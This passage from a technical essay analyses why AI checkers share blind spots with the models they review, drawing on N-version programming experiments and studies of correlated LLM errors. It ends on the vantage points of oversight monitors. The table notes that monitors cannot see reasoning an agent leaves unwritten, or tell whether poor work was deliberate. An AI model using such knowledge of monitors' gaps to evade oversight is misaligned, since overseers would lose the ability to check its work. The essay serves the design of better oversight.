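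The last column matters most when B checks work that A has already approved. Out of 1,000 errors, A misses 100, of which 82 are hard and 18 are ordinary. Hard errors make up a tenth of the errors A examined but about four fifths of those that reach B. The twin misses about 68 of those 100 errors and the complement misses about 4, even though both would have the same 10% miss rate on a fresh sample of errors. A developer can therefore learn much more about B by testing it on errors that A has missed. Engineers use a similar quantity, the β-factor, for the chance that when one component fails, its backup fails too.

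More twins would not help much. A third would reduce the joint miss rate from 6.8% to 5.5%. If their errors were independent, a third would reduce it from 1% to 0.1%.

Even 6.8% may be too low for twins, because the calculation treats every error in the hard tenth as equally hard. Suppose instead that both observers always miss the same 82% of those errors and always catch the other 18%. Their individual miss rates would not change, but the joint miss rate would rise to 8.2%. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, give the general form of this correction. The covariance between two programs' failures has one part that comes from differences between classes of input and another from differences within them. Testing the programs separately on each class reveals only the first part, and the authors expect the second to be positive in most cases.

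The joint miss rate also depends on which errors the system makes. If the hard class grew from a tenth to a fifth of all errors, A and its twin would both miss 13.5% of errors, even though neither observer had changed. A developer that measures the pair on one kind of programming task therefore cannot assume the same rate on another.

### Same method or different methods

Engineers encountered this problem in *N-version programming*, a form of design diversity. Several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions on each input and uses the majority's answer. Here $x$ is an input rather than an error, and $a(x)$ is the probability that a version fails on it. Advocates of the technique hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently.

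Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that this hope was mistaken even under ideal conditions. In their model, writing a program amounts to drawing one at random from all the programs that a team might write. Different teams make separate draws from the same distribution. The *difficulty* of an input, $\theta(x)$, is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on it. Since both programs have the same difficulty function, the covariance becomes a variance:

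$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(x)^2] = (E[\theta(x)])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta(x))$$

A variance cannot be negative, so the pair fails together at least as often as it would if the failures were independent, and exactly as often only if every input is equally difficult. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with a made-up population of four programs and five inputs. A random program fails 0.58% of the time, and two random programs fail together 0.37% of the time, compared with 0.003% if their failures were independent.

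The programs fail together even though the teams never communicate. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains why with the example of two pumps in an emergency cooling system. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, each set of conditions stops both pumps or neither, and the backup adds nothing. Likewise, if one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

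The twin in the worked example follows Eckhardt and Lee's model, with a variance of 5.76%. Two fresh sessions of the same language model with the same instructions fit Eckhardt and Lee's assumptions almost exactly, because both draw their answers from one distribution. Together they can catch more errors than one session does, since some misses are due to chance, but they cannot catch more than they would if their misses were independent.

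Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, so the variance turns back into a covariance:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A(x)]\,E[\theta_B(x)] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

If inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and both methods fail together less often than if their failures were independent. The complement in the worked example is such a case. There is little evidence that this happens in practice. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from the best-known experiment on N-version programming, and a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment with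 deliberately inserted errors. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

Different methods can help without a negative covariance. Let $J_{AA}$ be the joint failure rate of two programs written with method A, and define $J_{BB}$ and $J_{AB}$ in the same way. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$J_{AB} \le \sqrt{J_{AA}\,J_{BB}}$$

A mixed pair is therefore never worse than both of the same-method pairs, but it can be worse than the better one. An even observer that missed 70% of all errors would be a worse partner for A than the twin, despite being very different from A. However, two even observers that each miss 25% of errors jointly miss 6.25%, slightly fewer than two copies of A, although each alone is much worse than A. No general rule can settle the choice between a strong, similar observer and a weaker, different one, so competence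 has to be weighed against difference.

*Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies a closely related model to fault-finding methods and finds that the value of combining them depends on both how effective each one is and how they depend on each other.

Neither model gives the covariance for a particular pair, so someone has to measure it, and measuring a very low joint miss rate takes a lot of data. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in a thousand requires about 4,600 trials without a failure. For a pair of observers, each trial is a real error identified by other means, and a failure is an error that both observers miss.

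### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Eckhardt and Lee's argument is mathematical and does not establish whether difficulty varies enough to matter. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using a simplified anti-missile program. The program receives simulated radar reflections, checks fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

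Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote the program in Pascal. They worked from the same specification, which Knight and Leveson had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out shared faults.

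They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. Each run produced 241 values, and any discrepancy counted as a failure. The programs were individually very reliable. Of the 27, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1%.

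Two or more of the 27 programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Exactly two failed on 551 of these inputs, three on 343, four on 242, and between five and eight on 119. The most that failed together was eight, on two inputs.

Knight and Leveson compared the total with what independence predicts. If the programs fail independently with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_{27}$, it is easy to calculate the probability that none fails on an input, $P_0$, and the probability that exactly one does, $P_1$. The probability that more than one fails is $P_{\text{more}} = 1 - P_0 - P_1$. With $n$ inputs and $K$ coincident failures, the test statistic is

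$$z = \frac{K - nP_{\text{more}}}{\sqrt{nP_{\text{more}}(1-P_{\text{more}})}}$$

The test statistic measures how many standard deviations the number of coincident failures was above the number expected if the programs failed independently. A value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level, and the N-version programming experiment gave 100.51. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post about the experiment, puts the expected number at 127, about a tenth of the actual number.

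By Knight and Leveson's counts, a program picked at random failed on 0.07% of all inputs, but on about 1.8% of the inputs where another randomly picked program had failed, or 26 times as often. Failures were therefore far from independent, but most were not shared, so voting still helped. The average trio of programs, deciding by majority, failed on about 0.004% of inputs, roughly 18 times less often than the average single program. If failures had been independent at the same individual rates, the average trio would have been more than 600 times as reliable as the average single program. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some trios were less reliable than some single programs.

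### Why strangers made the same mistakes

The students had no common employer or code base, yet in a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, produced several faults that also appeared in other people's programs.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which appeared in two or more programs. For instance, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but with the limited precision the program used, it gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Other students had to test whether three points lie on a straight line. Such points can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees, but these students checked for only one of the two. One program failed 231 times because of this oversight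 and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

Knight and Leveson judged that the specification was not to blame for either mistake. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. They also suggest that compilers and testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. The same selection makes the errors that reach B harder than the ones A started with.

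Programs could fail on the same input without containing the same mistake. Knight and Leveson later reported that many of the faults behind coincident failures looked unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the programs. An auditor who finds no shared flaw in two observers' reasoning therefore has little assurance that the observers will catch different errors.

Shared training data is a plausible reason for AI reviewers to miss the same errors, but the students in the experiment failed together without being copies of one another. Some of the overlap between two AI reviewers therefore probably comes from the work itself, and replacing one of them with a model from another company, or with a person, would not remove that part.

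### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, strongly resisted the result, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson answered them nearly five years after the first results, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics mainly objected that Knight and Leveson had used a casual process, with no development standards imposed on the students and far too few acceptance tests at 200. They thought rigorous development would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had also tested the programs themselves and that the 200 tests were only an entry condition for the experiment. The students' programs also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. Separately, Shimeall and Leveson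 had found that extensive testing was unlikely to expose the faults that caused correlated failures.

The critics also argued that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. Its specification was six pages long, while a later UCLA experiment with six programs used a 64-page specification. Knight and Leveson answered that theirs was short because it left the choice of algorithm to the programmer. The UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, and the UCLA team had reported that this limited the diversity of its programs. The programs in both experiments were tiny by industrial standards. I find this reply convincing about the specifications, but it does not show what would happen in a large system, and Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result might not extend to other programs.

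Joseph objected to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure. If two programs give different wrong answers, the system can detect the disagreement, so he counted a failure only when a majority gave similar wrong answers. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has also failed, and that voting on each output value separately had not changed their results. Joseph's distinction matters for programs with many possible outputs, but less for observers that only approve or reject. If two such observers wrongly approve a patch, their verdicts are identical, so the system has no disagreement to detect.

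Finally, the critics said that their own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested for independence. The team had counted identical faults rather than inputs on which programs fail together. The best evidence comes from a larger study led by David Eckhardt of NASA, with 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs. Kelly, one of the critics, took part in the study, and its results also contradicted the assumption that the programs fail independently.

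### Language models write the versions

Coding agents can easily produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used them to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment. They gave the original specification to five agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which ran 23 models between them. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

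Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent ($z = 29.2$). The 21 programs that failed at least once often failed on exactly the same inputs, and using different agent systems made little difference. This happened in 34 of the 52 pairs from the same system and 87 of the 158 pairs from different systems. However, failures had no positive correlation in 32% of pairs from different systems, compared with 12% of pairs from the same system.

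Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but in a long, flat triangle this circle is larger than the smallest one that contains them. The students' programs also shared geometric mistakes, although the published ones involved angles. Students in the 1980s and language models learned to program in very different ways, so this similarity suggests that the task is one source of the overlap.

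Majority voting reduced the average failure rate by a factor of three, much less than in the earlier experiments:

| Experiment | Programs | Average failure rate, one program | Average failure rate, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 by students | 0.07% | 0.004% |
| NASA | 20 from four universities | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 by coding agents | 0.039% | 0.013% |

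Even the factor of three makes the agents look somewhat better than they should, because one program caused 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures and much of the improvement came from outvoting it. Voting did little about the circle mistake, because a trio usually failed if two of its programs made it. Ron and colleagues nevertheless call their results strong evidence for N-version programming, and 68% of trios had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. But all eleven Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests also had no failures, so on this task choosing the right agent would have worked better than choosing three at random. Both the 1986 experiment and this repeat use a single specification, so neither can show how much the overlap varies between tasks.

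Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered many more tasks. They had twelve models, mostly smaller or older, write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, and kept only the programs that passed three basic tests. If two programs fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ tests independently, they would be expected to share $F_iF_j/T$ failures. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more than that, as did 71.8% on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

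These percentages do not separate the effect of shared training from that of test difficulty. The prediction treats every test as equally hard, so programs with nothing in common except the problem could still fail together more often than predicted. Nogueira and colleagues reduce this problem by analysing the edge cases separately, but tests within each group still differ in difficulty. Comparing pairs of programs from the same model with pairs from different models is more informative, because both kinds of pair face the same tests. Failures overlapped more within a model than between models, and the gap roughly doubled on edge cases. Changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, had almost no effect.

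Voting among three programs delivered only part of the benefit expected if their errors were independent. Groups drawn from more than one model got 44% of that benefit, and groups from a single model got 27%. With five programs, the share stayed at 44% for mixed groups and fell to 24% for single-model groups, so adding more programs did not make up for their shared errors.

Groups of five programs from one model were still more reliable than mixed groups, even though their programs shared more failures. They solved 94% of problems completely, compared with 91% for mixed groups. The likely reason is that stronger models had more programs left after the basic tests and so supplied more of the single-model groups, which lowered the overall failure rate of the programs in those groups.

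## How far AI models from different developers make the same mistakes

Nogueira and colleagues found that programs written by different models shared fewer failures than programs written by the same model, but still more than they would if their failures were independent. Other researchers have measured this overlap across hundreds of models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to see whether two models gave the same wrong answer. But a developer choosing one model to check another needs to know how many of the other model's errors the checker would approve.

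### How researchers measure overlap

Suppose that models A and B answer the same 100 questions, each with four options, and each gets 80 right.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 70 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 10 (same wrong answer on 6) |

The models' raw agreement, the share of questions on which they give the same answer, is 76%. Most of that comes from questions both got right, so raw agreement largely reflects accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two unrelated models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. At 50% accuracy, the minimum is 25%.

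Another measure counts only the questions that both models got wrong. A and B gave the same wrong answer on 6 of those 10 (60%). Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

Goel and colleagues' own measure, *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement* (CAPA), keeps all the questions but subtracts the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

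$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, 76%. Two unrelated models with 80% accuracy would both be right on $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of questions and give the same wrong answer on $0.2 \times 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 1.3\%$. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is therefore 65.3%, and CAPA is 0.31. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated ones would. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two models that narrowly favour different answers still count as similar.

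In practice, models choose some wrong options more often than others, but both baselines assume that a model that errs is equally likely to choose any of them. If one wrong option accounts for 70% of errors and the other two account for 15% each, two unrelated models that both err will agree $0.7^2 + 2 \times 0.15^2 = 53.5\%$ of the time. The 60% agreement between A and B is then only slightly above chance.

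Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is. They take the cases in which at least one model of a pair is wrong, and calculate how often both give the same wrong answer. For A and B, this is 6 of 30, or 20%. For two unrelated models with error rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, the expected value is

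$$\frac{p_A\,p_B}{p_A + p_B - p_A\,p_B} \times h$$

The fraction is the probability that both are wrong when at least one is, which is 11.1% here. The factor $h$ is the probability that two of the other models choose the same answer when both are wrong on a question. With $h$ at 53.5%, the expected value is 5.9%. Rescaling the excess as CAPA does gives 0.15, compared with 0.17 if all wrong options were equally likely to be chosen. The correction is small here because most of the excess comes from A and B both being wrong on 10 questions, when 4 would be expected if their errors were independent. Tieman and Markou do not correct for that part, which may simply reflect that some questions are hard for every model.

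The correction can also remove too much. If all models have learned the same misconception, the formula will treat it as a tempting wrong answer and count agreement on it as chance. The corrected figure therefore shows how alike two models are compared with other pairs, but it can hide errors that nearly every model makes, which are the ones a checker from another developer is least likely to catch.

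None of these figures is a miss rate, which is the share of one model's errors that a checker approves. Suppose model B checks model A's answers by solving each question itself and approving A's answer if the two match. On 20 questions that A got wrong, B gets 10 right and repeats A's wrong answer on 6 of the other 10, so its miss rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%. Now suppose a better version of B gets 15 of the 20 right and repeats A's wrong answer on 4 of the other 5. Agreement when both are wrong rises from 60% to 80%, but the miss rate falls to 20%. A more capable checker can therefore catch more of A's errors even when its own errors are more like A's.

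### Hundreds of models on the same questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and 71 on Stanford's leaderboard, Helm. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% on Helm. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time. The chance figure is lower for Hugging Face because most questions on its leaderboard have ten options.

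Tempting wrong answers alone could explain these averages. If 76% of errors on every question fell on the same wrong option, that would produce Helm's 60% even if the models had nothing in common, and about 64% would produce the 42%. Differences between pairs of models are more informative, because every pair on a leaderboard answered the same questions.

Kim and colleagues used a regression to find which pairs of models agreed most when both were wrong. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while agreement was about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

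Accurate models may choose the same wrong answers more often because they reason alike. A simpler explanation is that they get the easy questions right, so a larger share of their errors is on hard questions, where one wrong option may be especially tempting. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although accurate models may favour the ones closest to being correct.

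Models sold under different company names may be the same model. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A developer who used one to check the other's answers would have caught almost none of these errors.

Kim and colleagues also graded models by using another model's answers as the answer key. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because it marked errors they shared with the judge as correct. The inflation was often greatest for models from the judge's own developer. The method also lowered the scores of more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as errors when the judge had answered incorrectly.

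Using many models does not remove the overlap in their mistakes. In a simulated job market, each firm had a language model rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the difference may not all be error.

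### Judges favour models that resemble them

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. They used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to calculate how similar each judge was to each model. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

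Goel and colleagues found that judge models gave higher scores to models that resembled them, including models from other families, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this correlation reflects ability, because models that resemble a capable judge also tend to be capable. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and was generally weaker for larger judges. A judge can favour a similar model by accepting more of its wrong answers or by rejecting fewer of its right ones, and these scores do not distinguish the two.

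Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues also found that popular models make more similar errors as they become more capable. CAPA adjusts for accuracy but not for tempting options, which could also explain this trend, as they could the one Kim and colleagues found. Whatever its cause, the trend makes it harder to find a capable checker whose errors differ from those of a capable producer.

Most of these models are now several generations old. Goel and colleagues used judges from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Ministral series, and the newest models in Kim and colleagues' hiring experiment date from 2024.

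### A newer comparison of 38 models

Tieman and Markou tested 38 models, including more recent ones such as GPT-5.6, on questions from ten benchmarks, asking each question five times. Across the 703 possible pairs of models, the two models in a pair still shared more wrong answers on average than the corrected baseline predicts.

The researchers wanted to predict which pairs would share fewer errors without using any questions with known answers. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and compared the responses using file compression. A compressor saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. If $C(x)$ is the compressed size of text $x$, and $xy$ is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

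$$\text{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

For example, if two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 180 bytes together, their distance is $(180-100)/120 = 0.67$. Two texts can also look different just because they use different characters. To remove that effect, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of each response, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the distances between the shuffled texts did not predict.

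Pairs of models that were further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers. The rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval excluded zero on only four. The corrected overlap was 0.167 among the pairs closest on the measure and 0.086 among those furthest apart. Similarity in meaning was not a useful guide by itself, since the overlap was about 0.14 for both the most and the least similar pairs.

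A developer could use this method to shortlist checkers without access to their weights or training data. But a correlation of −0.216 is weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation in ranks. Tieman and Markou also did not test whether choosing a more distant pair makes a system more reliable.

### Forecasts of real events

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, studied errors in forecasting, where models don't choose from a list of tempting wrong options. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. A model's error was its estimate minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like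 a single forecaster with some noise.

That conclusion is too strong, because every forecaster's error on a question is calculated from the same outcome. Two people who answer 50% to every question make identical errors, so their errors have a correlation of 1 even if they share no beliefs. Spiro compares the 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1–0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

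The direction of the errors is clearer evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", GPT-4o by an average of 12 percentage points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. Averaging their forecasts would not have removed this bias. The Metaculus crowd did much better, with a mean squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of the three models. However, the crowd could follow the news while a question was open, whereas the models saw only the question's title and background.

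### Why models from different developers err alike

The best-supported explanation is common ancestry. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same developer or base architecture agreed more, even after allowing for accuracy. This finding is correlational, and common ancestry does not explain why models with no known common ancestor also agree so often.

Overlapping training data is a plausible reason that models from different developers make the same mistakes, because developers all train on large parts of the public internet. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same coding errors. Ghanem attributes this to insecure habits in the public code the models learned from. The analysis is consistent with that explanation but does not test it, since some security errors may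 be easy to make regardless of training data.

Spiro also found that human forecasters before ChatGPT's release were most biased on largely the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from their training data. However, the correlation is based on only five topics and is not statistically significant.

Developers also use similar feedback training, in which people's ratings teach a model which answers to prefer. Spiro suggests that this and the models' similar architectures may contribute to their shared errors, but does not separate these causes from shared data. A model trained on another model's outputs could also learn that model's mistakes. Ghanem lists a common "teacher" model as a dependency that auditors should look for, but none of these studies measures how much a common teacher adds to the overlap in errors between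 developers' models.

If models make the same mistakes because they descend from the same base model, a developer can choose a checker with a different one. But if the mistakes come from training on the public internet, any checker trained on it may have the same blind spot.

### Whether a checker from another family catches more

Overlap on multiple-choice questions is only a proxy for a checker's miss rate. A checker can look for flaws in a proposed answer, which may be easier or harder than producing one. Much of its work involves code and actions, which have no fixed list of options. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested checking directly in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 openly available models to solve problems from nine benchmarks and to judge whether solutions were correct.

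The main measure, *verifier gain*, is the improvement in accuracy from using only the answers that the checker accepts. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 right and 12 wrong, so 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the checker accepted 80% of the wrong answers, the gain would be only 3 points.

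Checking helped most when the solver and the checker came from different model families, less when they came from the same family, and least when a model checked itself. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Goel and colleagues' scores could not show whether a judge's favouritism let errors through, but in these results checkers accepted more wrong answers from models in other families when those models' solutions resembled their own.

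Factors other than similarity between models explain part of the gap between self-checking and outside checking. A strong model's own errors tend to be on problems it finds hard, whereas the outside work it checks includes easier errors made by weaker models. Strong models may also have corrected some of their errors before the check begins. In Lu and colleagues' study, Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The gap between checking models from the same family and from other families is better evidence of the effect of similarity, because both groups include weak and strong solvers. However, Lu and colleagues define a family narrowly, so they count Qwen2.5 as outside the Qwen3 family even though both come from the same developer.

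Training also affects the gap. Lu and colleagues tested two generations of Qwen models before and after the training that teaches them to reason at length. After this training, the models accepted more of their own wrong answers but became more useful for checking answers from other model families.

Checking helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, where a proposed solution can be easier to verify than to find. It helped less with factual questions, because a checker without the relevant information has little to check the answer against. For these questions, a checker from another model family is useful only if it has that information.

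Two smaller comparisons help separate the effect of a second model's difference from the effect of its capability. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines errors that a model repeats each time it answers. The researchers detected errors by Qwen2.5-7B with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity, and then added information from a second model. At the same size, a second model from the Llama series helped more than one from the Qwen series. Larger models within a series also helped more, so difference and capability both seem to matter.

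*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compares a model's uncertainty about its own answers with a second model's uncertainty when reading them, as predictors of whether the answers are correct. For answers from OLMo-7B, the model's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.77, while the uncertainty of three outside models scored 0.81 to 0.88. For answers from Qwen-7B, the model's own uncertainty scored 0.82, and no outside score exceeded 0.75. The outside models were 21–29 percentage points more accurate than OLMo, but only 7–8 points more accurate than Qwen. The outside models therefore predicted errors better than the model's own uncertainty did only when they were much more capable than the model.

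### Newer models reviewing code and documents

In a more recent experiment with Codex and Claude, Xiang and colleagues studied errors that the models made naturally. They also reported how many failed programs each reviewer repaired.

| Author of the failed programs | Repaired by the author's own review | Repaired by the other model's review |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (33 failures) | 21 (64%) | 26 (79%) |
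| Claude (10 failures) | 3 (30%) | 3 (30%) |

Claude repaired five more of Codex's failures than Codex did, but Claude was also the stronger programmer. Codex repaired no more of Claude's failures than Claude did. Claude's ten failures are too few to rule out a real difference, but they give no sign that Codex could find errors that Claude could not. The main difference was in false alarms. Codex broke 13 of Claude's working programs when it reviewed them, while Claude's own review broke three.

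Song's reviewers checked documents as well as code. In the main comparison, a new session of the Claude model that had written the work found 56 of the 150 planted errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and both found 35. Both missed 43% of the errors, compared with the 36% expected if their misses had been independent. Switching to a reviewer from another developer reduced the overlap only slightly, from an average of 52% of findings shared between two Claude reviews to 46% between a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review.

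The best reviewer depended on the type of work. For technical tutorials, all six set-ups with an outside model scored higher than all four with Claude, on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. For code, a new Claude session scored highest. Song did not test these differences for significance, and the scoring may have been unfair to Claude because it matched words in the reviews to Korean descriptions of the errors, while 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English.

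Different training can help an outside model notice errors, but it can also leave gaps in the model's knowledge that cause false alarms. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms to such gaps. In 136 of those, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool associated with the original model did not exist.

Across these studies, outside checkers often catch more errors, but the advantage is usually modest and depends on the checker's ability. The advantage is clearest in Lu and colleagues' tests of openly available models. Xiang and colleagues used newer models but had few errors to compare, and Song used planted errors, which may differ from the ones Claude makes naturally.

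### Measuring one producer and one checker

A developer could avoid relying on these averages by testing the two models it plans to use. Ghanem proposes a *coincident-failure ratio* for this purpose:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{checker's miss rate on the producer's own errors}}{\text{checker's miss rate on errors from an independent source}}$$

If a checker misses 30% of the producer's errors but only 15% of similar errors from an independent source, the ratio of the two miss rates is 2. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio below 1 means the checker is especially good at catching this producer's errors. Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each class of fault, because a checker may share the producer's blind spot for one class but not another. The developer should also repeat the measurement whenever either model changes.

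The most important measures for choosing a checker are its miss rate on the producer's errors and its false-alarm rate. A checker that misses 10% of the producer's errors and 2% of other errors has a ratio of 5, but it is far more useful than one that misses 30% of both and has a ratio of 1. The ratio helps to explain why the miss rate on the producer's errors is high, and so to judge whether a different checker might do better.

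The independent errors also have to be as hard to find as the producer's own. If planted errors are easier for every checker, as they were for Tsui's models, the ratio will exceed 1 even for a checker that shares no blind spots with the producer. Testing several checkers on the same two sets of errors reduces this problem, because they all face the same difference in difficulty. Including a new session of the producer among the checkers would show how much an outside model adds.

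The hardest part is collecting enough of the producer's real errors, for example by running the code, investigating failures after release, or paying experts to look for them. With 100 errors in a class, a measured miss rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Measuring ten classes this precisely would require 1,000 known errors, and a new version of the producer may make different ones.

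## Observers with different evidence, and rules for combining their verdicts

The comparisons so far changed the checker's model but gave every checker the same material. If that material is false, a different model may not help. Suppose a company's AI agent proposes to pay an invoice, and three models from different developers check the payment against the invoice e-mail. If a fraudster has changed the bank account number in the e-mail, the payment will match the e-mail and all three models will approve it. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, describes this as one monitor counted three times. Three copies of a weaker model could do better if one read the invoice, another read the company's own file on the supplier, and the third read the supplier's web portal. The false invoice would then mislead only one of them.

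The formula for the joint miss rate leads to the same conclusion. If two observers both rely on a false document, $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ are close to 1 for every error that rests on it. If such errors make up 8% of the total, the observers jointly miss at least about 8%, however different their training. Giving observer B a separate record lowers $b(x)$ for those errors, but only if the record comes from a different source. If the company's file copies its bank details from invoice e-mails, a forged e-mail also puts false details in the file.

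### What an observer can look at

Observers can also differ in which parts of the agent's work they examine. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reviewed the options in May 2026. Its paper, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, charities and universities. The table covers the main vantage points, including two that matter for everyday checking: the agent's final output and the outcome of its work.

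| Vantage point | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | Whether the answer or report looks right | What the agent did to produce it |
| Action log | Commands, file changes and payments | Why the agent acted, or whether poor work was deliberate |
| Written reasoning | Plans and motives that the agent writes down | Anything the agent works out without writing it down |
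| Internal activations | Properties that researchers have learned to detect in the model's computations | Properties for which no reliable detector exists |
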